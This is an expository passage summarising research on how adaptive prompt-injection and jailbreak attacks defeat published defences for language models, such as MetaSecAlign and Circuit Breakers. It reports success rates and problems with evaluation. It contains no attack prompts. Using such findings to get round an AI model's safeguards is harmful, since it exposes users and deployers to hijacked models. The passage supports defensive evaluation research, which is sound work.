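All these success rates depend on the attacks that researchers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Three of the defences train models on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, is meant to protect models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads. The success rate against it rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. Another of the three, Circuit Breakers, is meant to stop jailbreaks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it every time.

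Nasr and colleagues did not test R2D2, CAT or MixAT, so these failures don't show how well those methods would do. The researchers distinguish training on examples prepared in advance from training that searches for new ones as the model changes. They write that only the second has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within a model family.

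Evaluation is also less reliable for text than for pictures. Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, and no automated test is as dependable as PGD is for pictures. They ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people together succeeded in every case.
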